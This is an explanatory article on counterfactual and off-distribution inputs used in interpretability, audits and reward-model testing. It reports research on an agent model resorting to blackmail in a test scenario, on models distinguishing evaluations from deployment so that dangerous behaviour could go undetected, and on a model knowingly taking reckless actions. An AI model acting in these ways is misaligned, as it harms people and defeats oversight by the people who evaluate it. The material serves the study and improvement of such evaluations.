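# Off-distribution counterfactual inputs in interpretability, evaluation and reward-model testing

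## Asking a model what it would do if its input were different

In a counterfactual query, a researcher changes a natural input to a trained AI model, or the internal state the model computes from one, then runs the model on the changed version and compares the new output with the old. For example, if a classifier rates a film review as favourable, but rates it much lower when the researcher hides the word "superb", the researcher concludes that the word mattered. People use these queries to explain single predictions, work out what the parts of a network do, check whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, and estimate how a model would act in situations that have not arisen yet. Many of the changed inputs are off-distribution, which roughly means that they are improbable or impossible among the cases the model's training covered. Researchers disagree about how much a model's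 output on such an input reveals about how the model ordinarily works.

### Models, tokens and activations

A trained model is a function fitted to examples. It takes an input x, which might be a photograph or a paragraph, and returns an output by a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand. During training an algorithm runs the model on examples, measures the error and shifts the weights in whatever direction makes the error smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where programmers write the instructions themselves. In symbols, training searches for weights θ that make this sum small:

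total error = ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(x_N; θ), y_N)

Here y₁ is the desired output for the training input x₁, and so on, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. Each term corresponds to one training example.

A language model is a function of this kind for text. It works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, so one prompt can lead to many continuations. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the probability of any whole string is the product of the probabilities of each token given the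 tokens before it. A passage can therefore be good English but very improbable under a particular model.

A language model computes its output in successive stages called layers. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the calculation as a running sum. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions in the text and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The layer also has a feed-forward block, which transforms that vector and adds the result to it. The vector that a network computes at one layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, a matrix turns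 the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Anyone with a copy of the weights can read all of these numbers and overwrite them partway through the calculation.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are ordinary tokens that become part of the input for every later token, so a researcher can edit them as easily as the prompt.

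A reward model has a different job. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its usual place in training: developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The standard way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives responses A and B to the same prompt the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

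P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead predicts that A wins about 88% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change any prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device". Some reward models learn from correctness labels instead. Each training response is labeled 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the score estimates the probability that a response is correct given the question, so a single score is meaningful on its own.

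### The four parts of a counterfactual query

Every counterfactual query has a natural starting point, a replacement rule, a quantity the researcher measures, and a claim the researcher draws from it. The replacement rule determines what replaces the removed part: zero, a mask token, an average, a value from another input, or generated text. If x is the starting point, x′ is the version the rule produces, and q is the quantity, the result of the query is q(x) − q(x′).

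The closest precedent for this description is *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which examines 26 methods for explaining a model's predictions and finds that three choices define each one: how it removes features of the input, which behaviour of the model it looks at, and how it summarises the effects of many removals. The first two correspond to the replacement rule and the quantity, and the third matters when a method combines many queries. The claim should be stated separately because the same difference can support a modest statement or an ambitious one. For example, a researcher who sees the probability fall when a mask replaces a word could report just that fact about two runs of a program, or could propose that the model judges reviews by their adjectives, which is a theory about every review it will ever process.

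Removing something to learn its effect is an old idea. Covert and colleagues connect it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance. They also connect it with subtractive counterfactuals, psychologists' term for taking an event out of a story and asking whether the ending changes. They cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people asked to undo a bad outcome tend to replace a surprising detail with a more ordinary one, for example by imagining that a driver who crashed on an unfamiliar road had taken his usual way home. Replacing part of an input with a mask token or a vector of zeros often does the opposite, turning an ordinary case into a strange one.

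Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.9 probability of being favourable. A researcher replaces "superb" with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, and the probability drops to 0.5. The difference of 0.4 becomes the word's importance score. Such explanations often appear as text with the important words highlighted and no mention of a second input. But Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that "important" only makes sense by comparison with an input that lacks the word, and that the replacement rule defines this input. The researcher could instead have deleted the word, leaving a review that ends "the acting is", replaced it with a vector of zeros, blocked the network's attention to that position,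 or averaged the output over words that might plausibly appear there. These rules produce different inputs and can give the same word different importance scores. Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision.

**Zeroing an attention head.** Here the researcher keeps the prompt, "The capital of France is", and changes something inside the network. At one layer, the researcher replaces the output of one attention head with zeros and lets the rest of the calculation continue. This is a form of ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with an uninformative value to see what is lost. The researcher measures how far the score for "Paris" falls, and might conclude that this head carries information about the country to the end of the sentence. Zeroing removes the head's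 contribution to a running sum that the later layers read. Those layers were trained with the head always contributing, so if its usual output is far from zero, they now receive a sum unlike the ones they were fitted to. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing, like adding random noise, can lead the model away from its natural activations and so undermine the analysis. Activation patching instead inserts an activation that the network computed in another run, but the combination with the current run's activations can still be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that all these methods rely on the assumption that the altered states are realistic for the model, which often goes untested.

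**Inserting a sentence into a chain of thought.** In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use a scenario in which a model, acting as an agent, may resort to blackmail. The researcher takes a chain of thought that leads to blackmail, stops it partway, adds a sentence that expresses doubt or raises an ethical concern, and lets the model continue. Because each continuation is a random draw, the researcher has to sample many and compare how often they end in blackmail with and without the sentence. The comparison tests whether considerations of that kind affect the decision. Even when the edited text is fluent and sensible, the model might not have written the added sentence itself. Macar and colleagues call an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if it would not have, as with a sentence that the researcher composed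 or copied from another context.

A reward model for mathematics normally receives a problem together with a worked solution. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) delete the problem, keep the solution and measure how much the score changes. A small change can suggest that the reward model hardly uses the problem, and they conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question. That conclusion goes well beyond the measurement, because "the probability that this solution is correct given the question" no longer has a clear meaning once the problem is gone, even though the reward model still returns a number.

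### The common difficulty

In all four examples, the computer gives a definite answer that correctly records what the model does with the changed input. Hase and colleagues make this point against a looser version of the worry. For a single trained model, they argue, there is no mystery about why its confidence dropped, because someone replaced the features and that changed the prediction. The problem arises when the researcher uses that answer to support a claim about how the model handles ordinary reviews, prompts and solutions. Training constrained the model on natural cases like these, but it never included the changed input x′. Since x′ has no term in the sum of errors given earlier, training never adjusted the weights toward a desired output for it. The model's output for x′ is a by-product of fitting the model to other inputs.

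Hase and colleagues give an extreme case in which someone trains a classifier on a sentiment dictionary to judge single words, then explains its predictions by masking. Because each input is one word long, masking it always leaves a lone mask token. The importance of every word, whether "superb" or "dreadful", is therefore measured against the model's output for that token. The token never occurred in the dictionary, so the training data did not determine that output.

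Few real cases are this bad. A model that gave sensible outputs only for its own training examples would be useless, and some counterfactual queries use inputs very close to the training data. Macar and colleagues also study a model that screens job applicants, using prompts that keep the résumé constant and vary the name at the top between stereotypically male and female, Black and White names. A recruiter might well receive any of these versions. Such a query compares two ordinary inputs, so its result bears directly on how the model treats ordinary applicants. How far a query strays from familiar inputs depends mostly on the replacement rule, which researchers tend to describe least when they report results.

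### Why safety work depends on such queries

In a typical audit, such as the name swap, a regulator or developer changes a protected attribute to find out whether it affects a decision. Explanations of individual decisions work the same way, as does much of the research into what a network's internal parts do. If the altered input causes behaviour that the model does not show in normal use, an auditor may report a dependence that does not exist or miss one that does. Developers also train language models to raise a reward model's score, so a mistaken belief about what the score responds to can lead to a mistaken belief about what the language model has learned to do.

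Pre-release tests have the same structure, though testers seldom describe them this way. The baseline is the model in use by real users. The tester replaces those circumstances with invented ones, such as a fictional company with incriminating e-mails in its archive, counts how often the model does something harmful, and draws a conclusion about deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It adds that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from deployment, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. This ability, together with any change in behaviour that results from it, is called evaluation awareness.

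Developers rely on these queries in their own safety assessments. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the technical report that accompanies the model's release), Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a test in which Anthropic inhibited the internal representations of evaluation awareness. This test combined two counterfactuals, an invented scenario and an altered network. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used both behavioural tests and interpretability analyses, and concluded from the interpretability analyses that Mythos 5 is aware that certain reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its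 estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents connected with cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain.

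## What counts as an input off the distribution

An input is off-distribution when it is improbable or impossible under a reference distribution, meaning a set of cases together with how often each one occurs. An input is impossible if it lies outside the distribution's support, the region where the distribution puts any probability. Researchers may also treat an input inside the support as off-distribution if it is rare enough, though no mathematical rule sets how rare it must be. Grant and colleagues apply the stricter criterion, lying outside the support, to activations. They call an altered activation divergent if it lies outside the support of the natural activations for the class the researcher was aiming at, so whether an activation is divergent depends on both the class and the model.

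Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that researchers use the term ambiguously and may therefore mistake progress in limited cases for general progress. One ambiguity is whether an off-distribution input is an outlier, which the reference distribution rarely produces, or an input from a different source. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use an example to show that these are separate properties. Suppose natural values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a second process produces values with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The second process's values all fall near 0, where the natural curve is highest, so none of them is an outlier even though they came from a different source. Their average log density under the natural curve is −0.92, against −1.42 for natural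 values themselves. Counterfactual queries raise both questions, because a replacement rule produces one changed case at a time and, when applied to many natural inputs, a second distribution.

### Five reference distributions

The training data are the inputs on which training reduced the model's total error. They are a finite list, so if the distribution were only that list, every new film review would be off it. Researchers therefore usually use "the distribution" to mean the wider population of reviews that the list samples.

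The activations seen in ordinary runs are the vectors the model produces at a given layer and position when it processes natural inputs. A researcher with the weights can collect as many as needed, but must choose which natural inputs to run.

The text a model would write is drawn from a distribution over continuations that depends on all the preceding text. This distribution changes with every prompt and every added sentence.

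Deployment traffic, the requests that users and other programs send after release, rarely matches the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call such shifts the norm and give examples such as medical images from different hospitals and speech in different accents.

For a reward model, the relevant cases are the responses that raters compared, with their prompts, or the solutions labeled for correctness. Those responses came from particular language models, so a fluent response from a newer model may not closely resemble any of them.

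An input can be usual under one distribution and unusual under another. "I should stop and ask whether this is ethical" is ordinary English, and the training data of a large language model very probably contain many sentences like it. The same sentence is off-policy when it is inserted at the wrong point in a chain of thought, and Macar and colleagues apply that label even to sentences that the same model wrote in a different chain of thought. An input can also be unlike anything in the training data but produce activations similar to those of training inputs. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because the network's training had never required the features that separate the two animals.

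### Impossible values and impossible combinations

Some inputs are off the distribution because one part of them takes a value that never occurs. Examples are a mask token that never appeared in training and a vector of zeros at a place where the activation is never near zero. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006), a paper on statistical method in political science, gives a more everyday example. A linear model that predicts $1,000 more annual income for one more year of education also predicts $50,000 more for 50 more years.

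An impossible combination is made entirely of ordinary values. For example, if a familiar exam question is paired with the correct answer to a different familiar question, every sentence may have occurred in the training data, but never in that pairing. Similarly, King and Zeng ask what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 with everything else about it unchanged. Their data include many autocracies, but none similar enough to Canada in its other measured characteristics.

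Activation patching can easily produce such combinations. In a simplified version of an example from Grant and colleagues, every natural activation has two coordinates and lies on a circle of radius 1. A researcher combines the first coordinate of the natural point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of the natural point (0, 1) to get (1, 1). This point is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre, so it is off the circle, even though each of its coordinates has a value that occurs in natural points. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural points always gives another natural point only if the natural set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A filled rectangle with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition, but circles, balls and tilted ellipses do not.

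A program can catch an impossible value fairly easily by comparing each part of the input with its usual range. This check misses unnatural combinations of values that are each within range. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deliberately planted extra pathways in language models, which were pieces of computation that stayed inactive on all of their test prompts. One type of pathway acted on 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

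### Distribution shift, adversarial inputs and causal counterfactuals

Distribution shift is a difference between two populations of cases, usually a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Li and colleagues divide it into covariate shift, which leaves the correct label unchanged (cartoons of cats replace photographs of cats), and semantic shift, which introduces new classes (a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given a picture of an aeroplane). People who study shift mostly want to know whether the model still gives correct answers. In a counterfactual query, the researcher creates the unusual case deliberately, and it may have no correct answer. For example, a review with its only adjective masked has no agreed correct rating.

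An adversarial input is one found by searching for inputs that make the model fail. Grant and colleagues, citing earlier work on such attacks, note that it can be on or off the natural manifold. Most counterfactual queries are not adversarial, because they apply a rule such as "replace with zero" and involve no search. The boundary is less clear when a researcher trains an intervention to produce a chosen output, since the training is itself a search and may find unnatural activations that produce that output.

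In causal inference, a counterfactual is an outcome that nobody observed. King and Zeng's example is the degree of conflict between two countries, which is Y₁ if both are democracies and Y₀ otherwise. A pair of countries is in only one condition at a given time, so the data contain only one of the two outcomes and the statistician must estimate the other. With a trained AI model, no outcome is missing, because the researcher can run the model on both versions of an input. The statistical work still carries over well, because statisticians also use fitted models to answer questions far from their data. King and Zeng point out that a fitted model gives no warning when this happens, and a regression returns a number for any input.

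### Overlap and the convex hull

To estimate the effect of a treatment by comparing people who received it with people who did not, a statistician needs similar people in both groups. This condition is called overlap, or positivity. Let T be 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, and let X stand for everything measured about a person beforehand. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given those characteristics, e(X) = P(T = 1 | X), and overlap requires

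0 < e(X) < 1

for everyone in the population. If a hospital gives a drug to every patient over 80, then e(X) = 1 for those patients, and its records contain no untreated 85-year-old to compare them with. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that where the score is exactly 0 or 1 there is a "philosophic difficulty" in even thinking about the counterfactual outcome.

To apply overlap to inputs, let X be the part of an input that the researcher leaves alone and T the part that changes. Overlap then means that the replacement sometimes occurs in that context in the reference distribution. Swapping the name on a résumé satisfies this fairly well. A mask token that never occurred in training fails it for every review, and the answer to a different question fails it for the question at hand. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional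 covariates* that overlap gets harder to satisfy as X grows, because a richer X comes closer to predicting T perfectly. Long prompts plausibly have the same effect. Many words could follow "The film was", but far fewer sentences could naturally follow three pages of a particular argument.

King and Zeng offer a test that needs no propensity score. The convex hull of a data set is the smallest region that contains all the points and every straight line between them. For one variable it runs from the minimum to the maximum, and for two it is a polygon. A point x lies in the hull of the data x₁, …, x_n exactly when some weights γ₁, …, γ_n satisfy

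γ₁x₁ + … + γ_nx_n = x, with every γᵢ ≥ 0 and γ₁ + … + γ_n = 1.

For the data points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) is inside the convex hull, with weights ½, ¼ and ¼. The point (3, 3) is outside, although 3 is within the range of each coordinate, so the test can catch impossible combinations. Computing the whole hull is impractical with many variables, but a standard linear-programming routine can check in seconds whether suitable weights exist.

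They also prove why answers far from the data depend on the choice of model. Let g₁ and g₂ be two models that fit about equally well at X*, a central point of the data, and suppose that their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. Then

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · ‖x − X*‖ + |g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)|

where ‖x − X*‖ is the distance from x to X*. The last term is close to zero. If the slopes are at most 2 and 3, the two predictions can differ by up to about 5 one unit from X* and by up to about 50 ten units away. This is only an upper limit, and two models may happen to agree far from the data. But there are no observations there to show which of them is right, so a researcher who searches for a better-fitting model gains nothing. Points outside the hull are generally farther from the data, which is why King and Zeng treat extrapolation (a question about a point outside the hull) as more hazardous than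 interpolation (a question about a point inside it).

They applied the test to 5,814 country-years of political data, switching every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa. Only 28.4% of the resulting counterfactuals fell inside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in 1996 was outside. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a later response defending these checks, recommends them when the researcher is unsure of the model's functional form, which it considers the usual situation.

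The hull can also contain empty regions, and a point in one of them passes the test despite having no data nearby. The number of dimensions is a more serious problem for AI models. King and Zeng's data had about seven variables, whereas an activation can have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used activations from a trained image network to check how many ordinary test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 randomly chosen coordinates, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside. With 20 coordinates it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, which is about eleven trillion at d = 100. In a large network, the test would therefore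 reject nearly every natural input along with the edited ones. King and Zeng's argument about model dependence still holds, but researchers need other ways to measure distance.

### Measuring distance from natural cases

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the changed point x′ to the closest natural point in a reference sample:

d_NN(x′) = min over i of ‖x′ − xᵢ‖

On the circle of radius 1, with a dense sample, the patched point (1, 1) is 0.41 from its nearest natural point. Whether that is large depends on how far apart the natural points are. With only twelve evenly spaced natural points, one of them at (1, 0), the patched point is 0.52 from its nearest neighbour, and so is every natural point. When the sample is sparse, this distance can therefore fail to distinguish the patched point from natural ones, and samples are always sparse in thousands of dimensions.

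Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean μ of the natural points, counting a step as longer in directions where those points vary little:

d_M(x′) = √((x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because natural points seldom have coordinates of opposite sign. The measure can therefore detect unlikely combinations of values. When the data have several classes, Li and colleagues' version uses the distance to the nearest class mean.

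It cannot capture any shape other than an ellipse-like cloud. The mean of the natural points always scores zero, even when no natural point lies near it. This matters for the common replacement rule that inserts an average activation. Zhang and Wischik give the general reason that, in high dimensions, the point of highest density can be in a region where samples almost never fall. With 1,000 independent coordinates that each follow a standard bell curve, nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 units from the mean, although the density is highest at the mean.

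Local principal components take account of curvature. The method finds the natural points nearest to x′, fits the flat surface that captures most of their variation (95% in Grant and colleagues' version), and measures how far x′ sticks out from that surface. If x₀ is the nearest natural point and P projects onto the directions of the surface, then

d_PCA(x′) = ‖(I − P)(x′ − x₀)‖

where I is the identity matrix. Near any one point a circle looks like a straight line, so the distance is measured at right angles to that line. For the circle, with a dense sample, the three measures give:

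| Measure | Natural point | Patched point (1, 1) | Average (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | about 0 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| Local principal components | about 0 | 0.41 | 1 |

The local method does not detect movement along the surface. Grant and colleagues mention patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. If the natural values of a feature lie along a straight line from 0 to 1, a value of 15 on the same line scores zero on local principal components, even though the nearest natural value is 14 away.

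All three measures work on vectors, so when applied to a network's activations they also miss whatever the network has discarded. For the classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, Li and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. This means a randomly chosen dog would score as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar image 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure therefore fails to detect dogs, but a low score for a dog may be correct if the aim is to learn whether the later layers received a familiar kind of vector. The classifier's confidence is no better as a test for strange inputs, since some natural images are ambiguous and some strange ones get confident labels.

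Text has a measure of its own. Perplexity summarises how surprising a passage of n tokens is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(t_n | t₁, …, t_{n−1})])

If three tokens have probabilities ½, ¼ and ⅛, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity measures how far a text is from what the scoring model would write. The scoring model can be the model under study or a different one, so a paper should state which it used.

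Because perplexity is an average, it can hide one very strange token. A passage of 100 tokens with probability ½ each has a perplexity of 2. Change one of those probabilities to one in a million, and the perplexity rises only to 2.28. Low perplexity does not guarantee that a passage is typical either. If each token has two options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the string that takes the likelier option 100 times in a row has the lowest possible perplexity, but the model would generate it about once in 10²² attempts. Density scores for images behave similarly. Zhang and Wischik describe an experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues in which a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher density to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of the kind it was trained on.

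A discriminator is a second model, trained to tell edited cases from natural ones. Given equal numbers of each, the best possible discriminator gives an input x this probability of being edited:

D(x) = p_edited(x) / (p_edited(x) + p_natural(x))

If x is nine times as likely under the replacement rule as under the natural distribution, D(x) is 0.9. D'Amour and colleagues connect this with overlap. They prove that under a strict form of overlap, where the propensity score stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero, no classifier can identify the group correctly more than a fraction 1 − η of the time. If the two groups are edited and natural cases, and a discriminator is right 99% of the time, then η can be at most 0.01. A discriminator that does no better than chance is much weaker evidence that the groups do overlap, because a stronger one might have told them apart.

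Discriminators need examples of the edits in advance, and they estimate where a case came from, which may not show whether it is unusual. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the ideal discriminator assigns the value 0 a 91% probability of coming from the second process, although 0 is also the most likely value under the natural process. Testers who compare simulated deployments with real ones face the same ambiguity. A discriminator may also succeed by using a detail that the model under study ignores. The distance measures share this weakness because none of them measures how the model responds to the difference. Liu and Chen found that distances measured at the point of a patch did not reliably indicate whether the patch misleads.

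## Why an answer off the training data may say little about normal behaviour

The argument against relying on off-distribution queries has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training constrains a model's outputs only on inputs that resemble its training data.
2. On other inputs, the outputs depend on the architecture, the random seed and the training settings.
3. A counterfactual query often takes one of its two outputs from such an input.
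4. The result of the query therefore reflects those factors as well as what the model learned.

The random seed is a number that determines the arbitrary choices in training, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training settings include the size of each adjustment to the weights and any penalty on large weights. The argument is stronger when training does little to constrain the model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data, and when the arbitrary choices strongly affect that behaviour.

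### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose the training data contain only two points: (0, 0), with desired output 0, and (1, 1), with desired output 1. Consider two functions:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 4·x₁·(1 − x₂)

Both f and g give 0 at (0, 0). At (1, 1) the extra term in g is 4 · 1 · 0 = 0, so both give 1, and no test on these data can distinguish them. Suppose a researcher measures how much x₂ matters at (1, 1) by replacing it with zero. At (1, 0), f still gives 1, but g gives 1 + 4 = 5, a change of 4. Any other number in place of the 4 would fit the data equally well and give a different change, so the data put no limit on the importance of x₂. Shapley values, which average over several removals, also differ between the two functions.

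Setting x₁ to zero gives (0, 1), which is also absent from the data, yet both functions give 0 there. They agree only because of which two functions were chosen, since the function x₂ also fits the data and gives 1 at that point. More data would not necessarily help. If the data filled the whole line x₁ = x₂, the function x₁ + 4·(x₁ − x₂) would match f everywhere on it and still give 5 at (1, 0).

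When several functions fit the training data, the starting weights can determine which one the model learns. Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained to output 1 at (1, 1). The error there depends only on w₁ + w₂, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. If the weights start at 0 and 0, they finish at ½ and ½, and setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by ½. If they start at 1 and −1, they finish at 1½ and −½, and the same change raises the output by ½. Both models fit the data perfectly, but an explanation based on setting x₂ to zero would give the effect of x₂ opposite signs in the two models.

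*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) derives the general linear case. If some input coordinates are zero in every training example, the training error does not depend on their weights, so those weights keep their starting values. A penalty on large weights would shrink them instead, so the model's answer off the training data would depend on a training setting. The paper also proves related results for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. If the data vary slightly in those coordinates, with standard deviation σ, training can determine the weights, but in the linear case the number of examples must grow in proportion to 1/σ². Variation a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many examples. Developers can add noise to the data so that training determines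 these weights, but this somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

A dishonest developer could change how a model responds to inputs unlike the training data in order to mislead anyone trying to explain its decisions. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) describe a bank whose loan model gives a weight of 0.9 to the applicant's gender and 0.1 to income. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It then adds 1,000 · (0.4 · income − tax) to the model's score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and an explanation based on them suggests that gender hardly matters. Anders and colleagues prove a general version for data on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Their result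 concerns a classifier's gradients, which are the rates at which its output responds to small changes in each feature. For any classifier, there is another that gives the same output everywhere on the manifold but has gradients there that closely match almost any pattern chosen in advance.

The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one when nobody is trying to deceive. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on experiments with trained networks.

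### How much the random seed matters

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The models in a group usually differed only in their random seed and did about equally well on ordinary test data. The researchers then ran stress tests, some of which, like a counterfactual query, made a chosen change to a single input and compared the outputs. According to *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a later summary, performance varied much more across seeds on the stress tests than on ordinary test data, sometimes by an order of magnitude. The seed affected image classifiers' sensitivity to pixelation, language models' sensitivity to information about gender, and medical imaging models' sensitivity to the type of camera. D'Amour and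 colleagues connect the problem with a lack of positivity (the overlap condition from causal inference), meaning that the training data do not contain the cases that would distinguish one candidate model from another.

The seed also affects behaviour on ordinary inputs, to varying degrees. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models with different seeds disagreed about the next token. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones, which is consistent with the argument that sparse data constrain a model less. After a period of divergence, larger models converged again faster late in training, while smaller ones never did. The seed may therefore matter less in today's large models than in the small ones used in most of these experiments, but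 this result applies to natural text, not to masks or edited activations.

Other evidence suggests that outputs far from the training data can be predictable. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on data that differed from the training data to varying degrees. As the difference grew, the predictions moved closer to the best constant guess, which is the single answer that would minimise training error if the input were ignored. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data. In the networks they examined closely, unfamiliar inputs produced smaller activations in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the constants that each layer adds. The trend was fairly consistent across architectures and five training runs, but it had exceptions,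 including adversarial inputs.

If a masked input behaved this way, the query would compare the model's prediction with the one it makes without information, which is close to what people want from an importance score. But Kang and colleagues found a tendency across whole datasets, and a sentence with one masked word still contains most of its evidence. Their result weakens the claim that off-distribution outputs are arbitrary, though it doesn't show what the model will predict for a particular masked sentence.

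### Removing features and retraining

Researchers often test an importance method by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that accuracy may fall because the removed features contained information the model needed, or because the altered images are so unfamiliar that the model fails on them even though they still contain enough information.

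Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the top fraction with the dataset's average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on such images, unfamiliarity should no longer explain its errors. Removing the pixels that a good importance method ranks highest should cause a large fall in accuracy.

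Hooker and colleagues tested a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained most of the information needed for the task, although the original network could not use it.

Hooker and colleagues then compared 18 versions of importance methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition. Three popular methods did no better than a random ranking: plain gradients, Guided Backprop, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. All three had seemed to work without retraining. A standard edge detector, which ignores the model, did as well as these methods or better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad,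 which add random noise to the image many times and average the squared gradients or take the gradients' variance, did far better than random.

ROAR has its own bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the maps of pixel importance before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They attribute this to the shape of the removed region. On bird photographs, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when the removed half was a single random rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Part of the advantage of these two methods may therefore come from the shape of what they remove.

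### What people expect an importance score to mean

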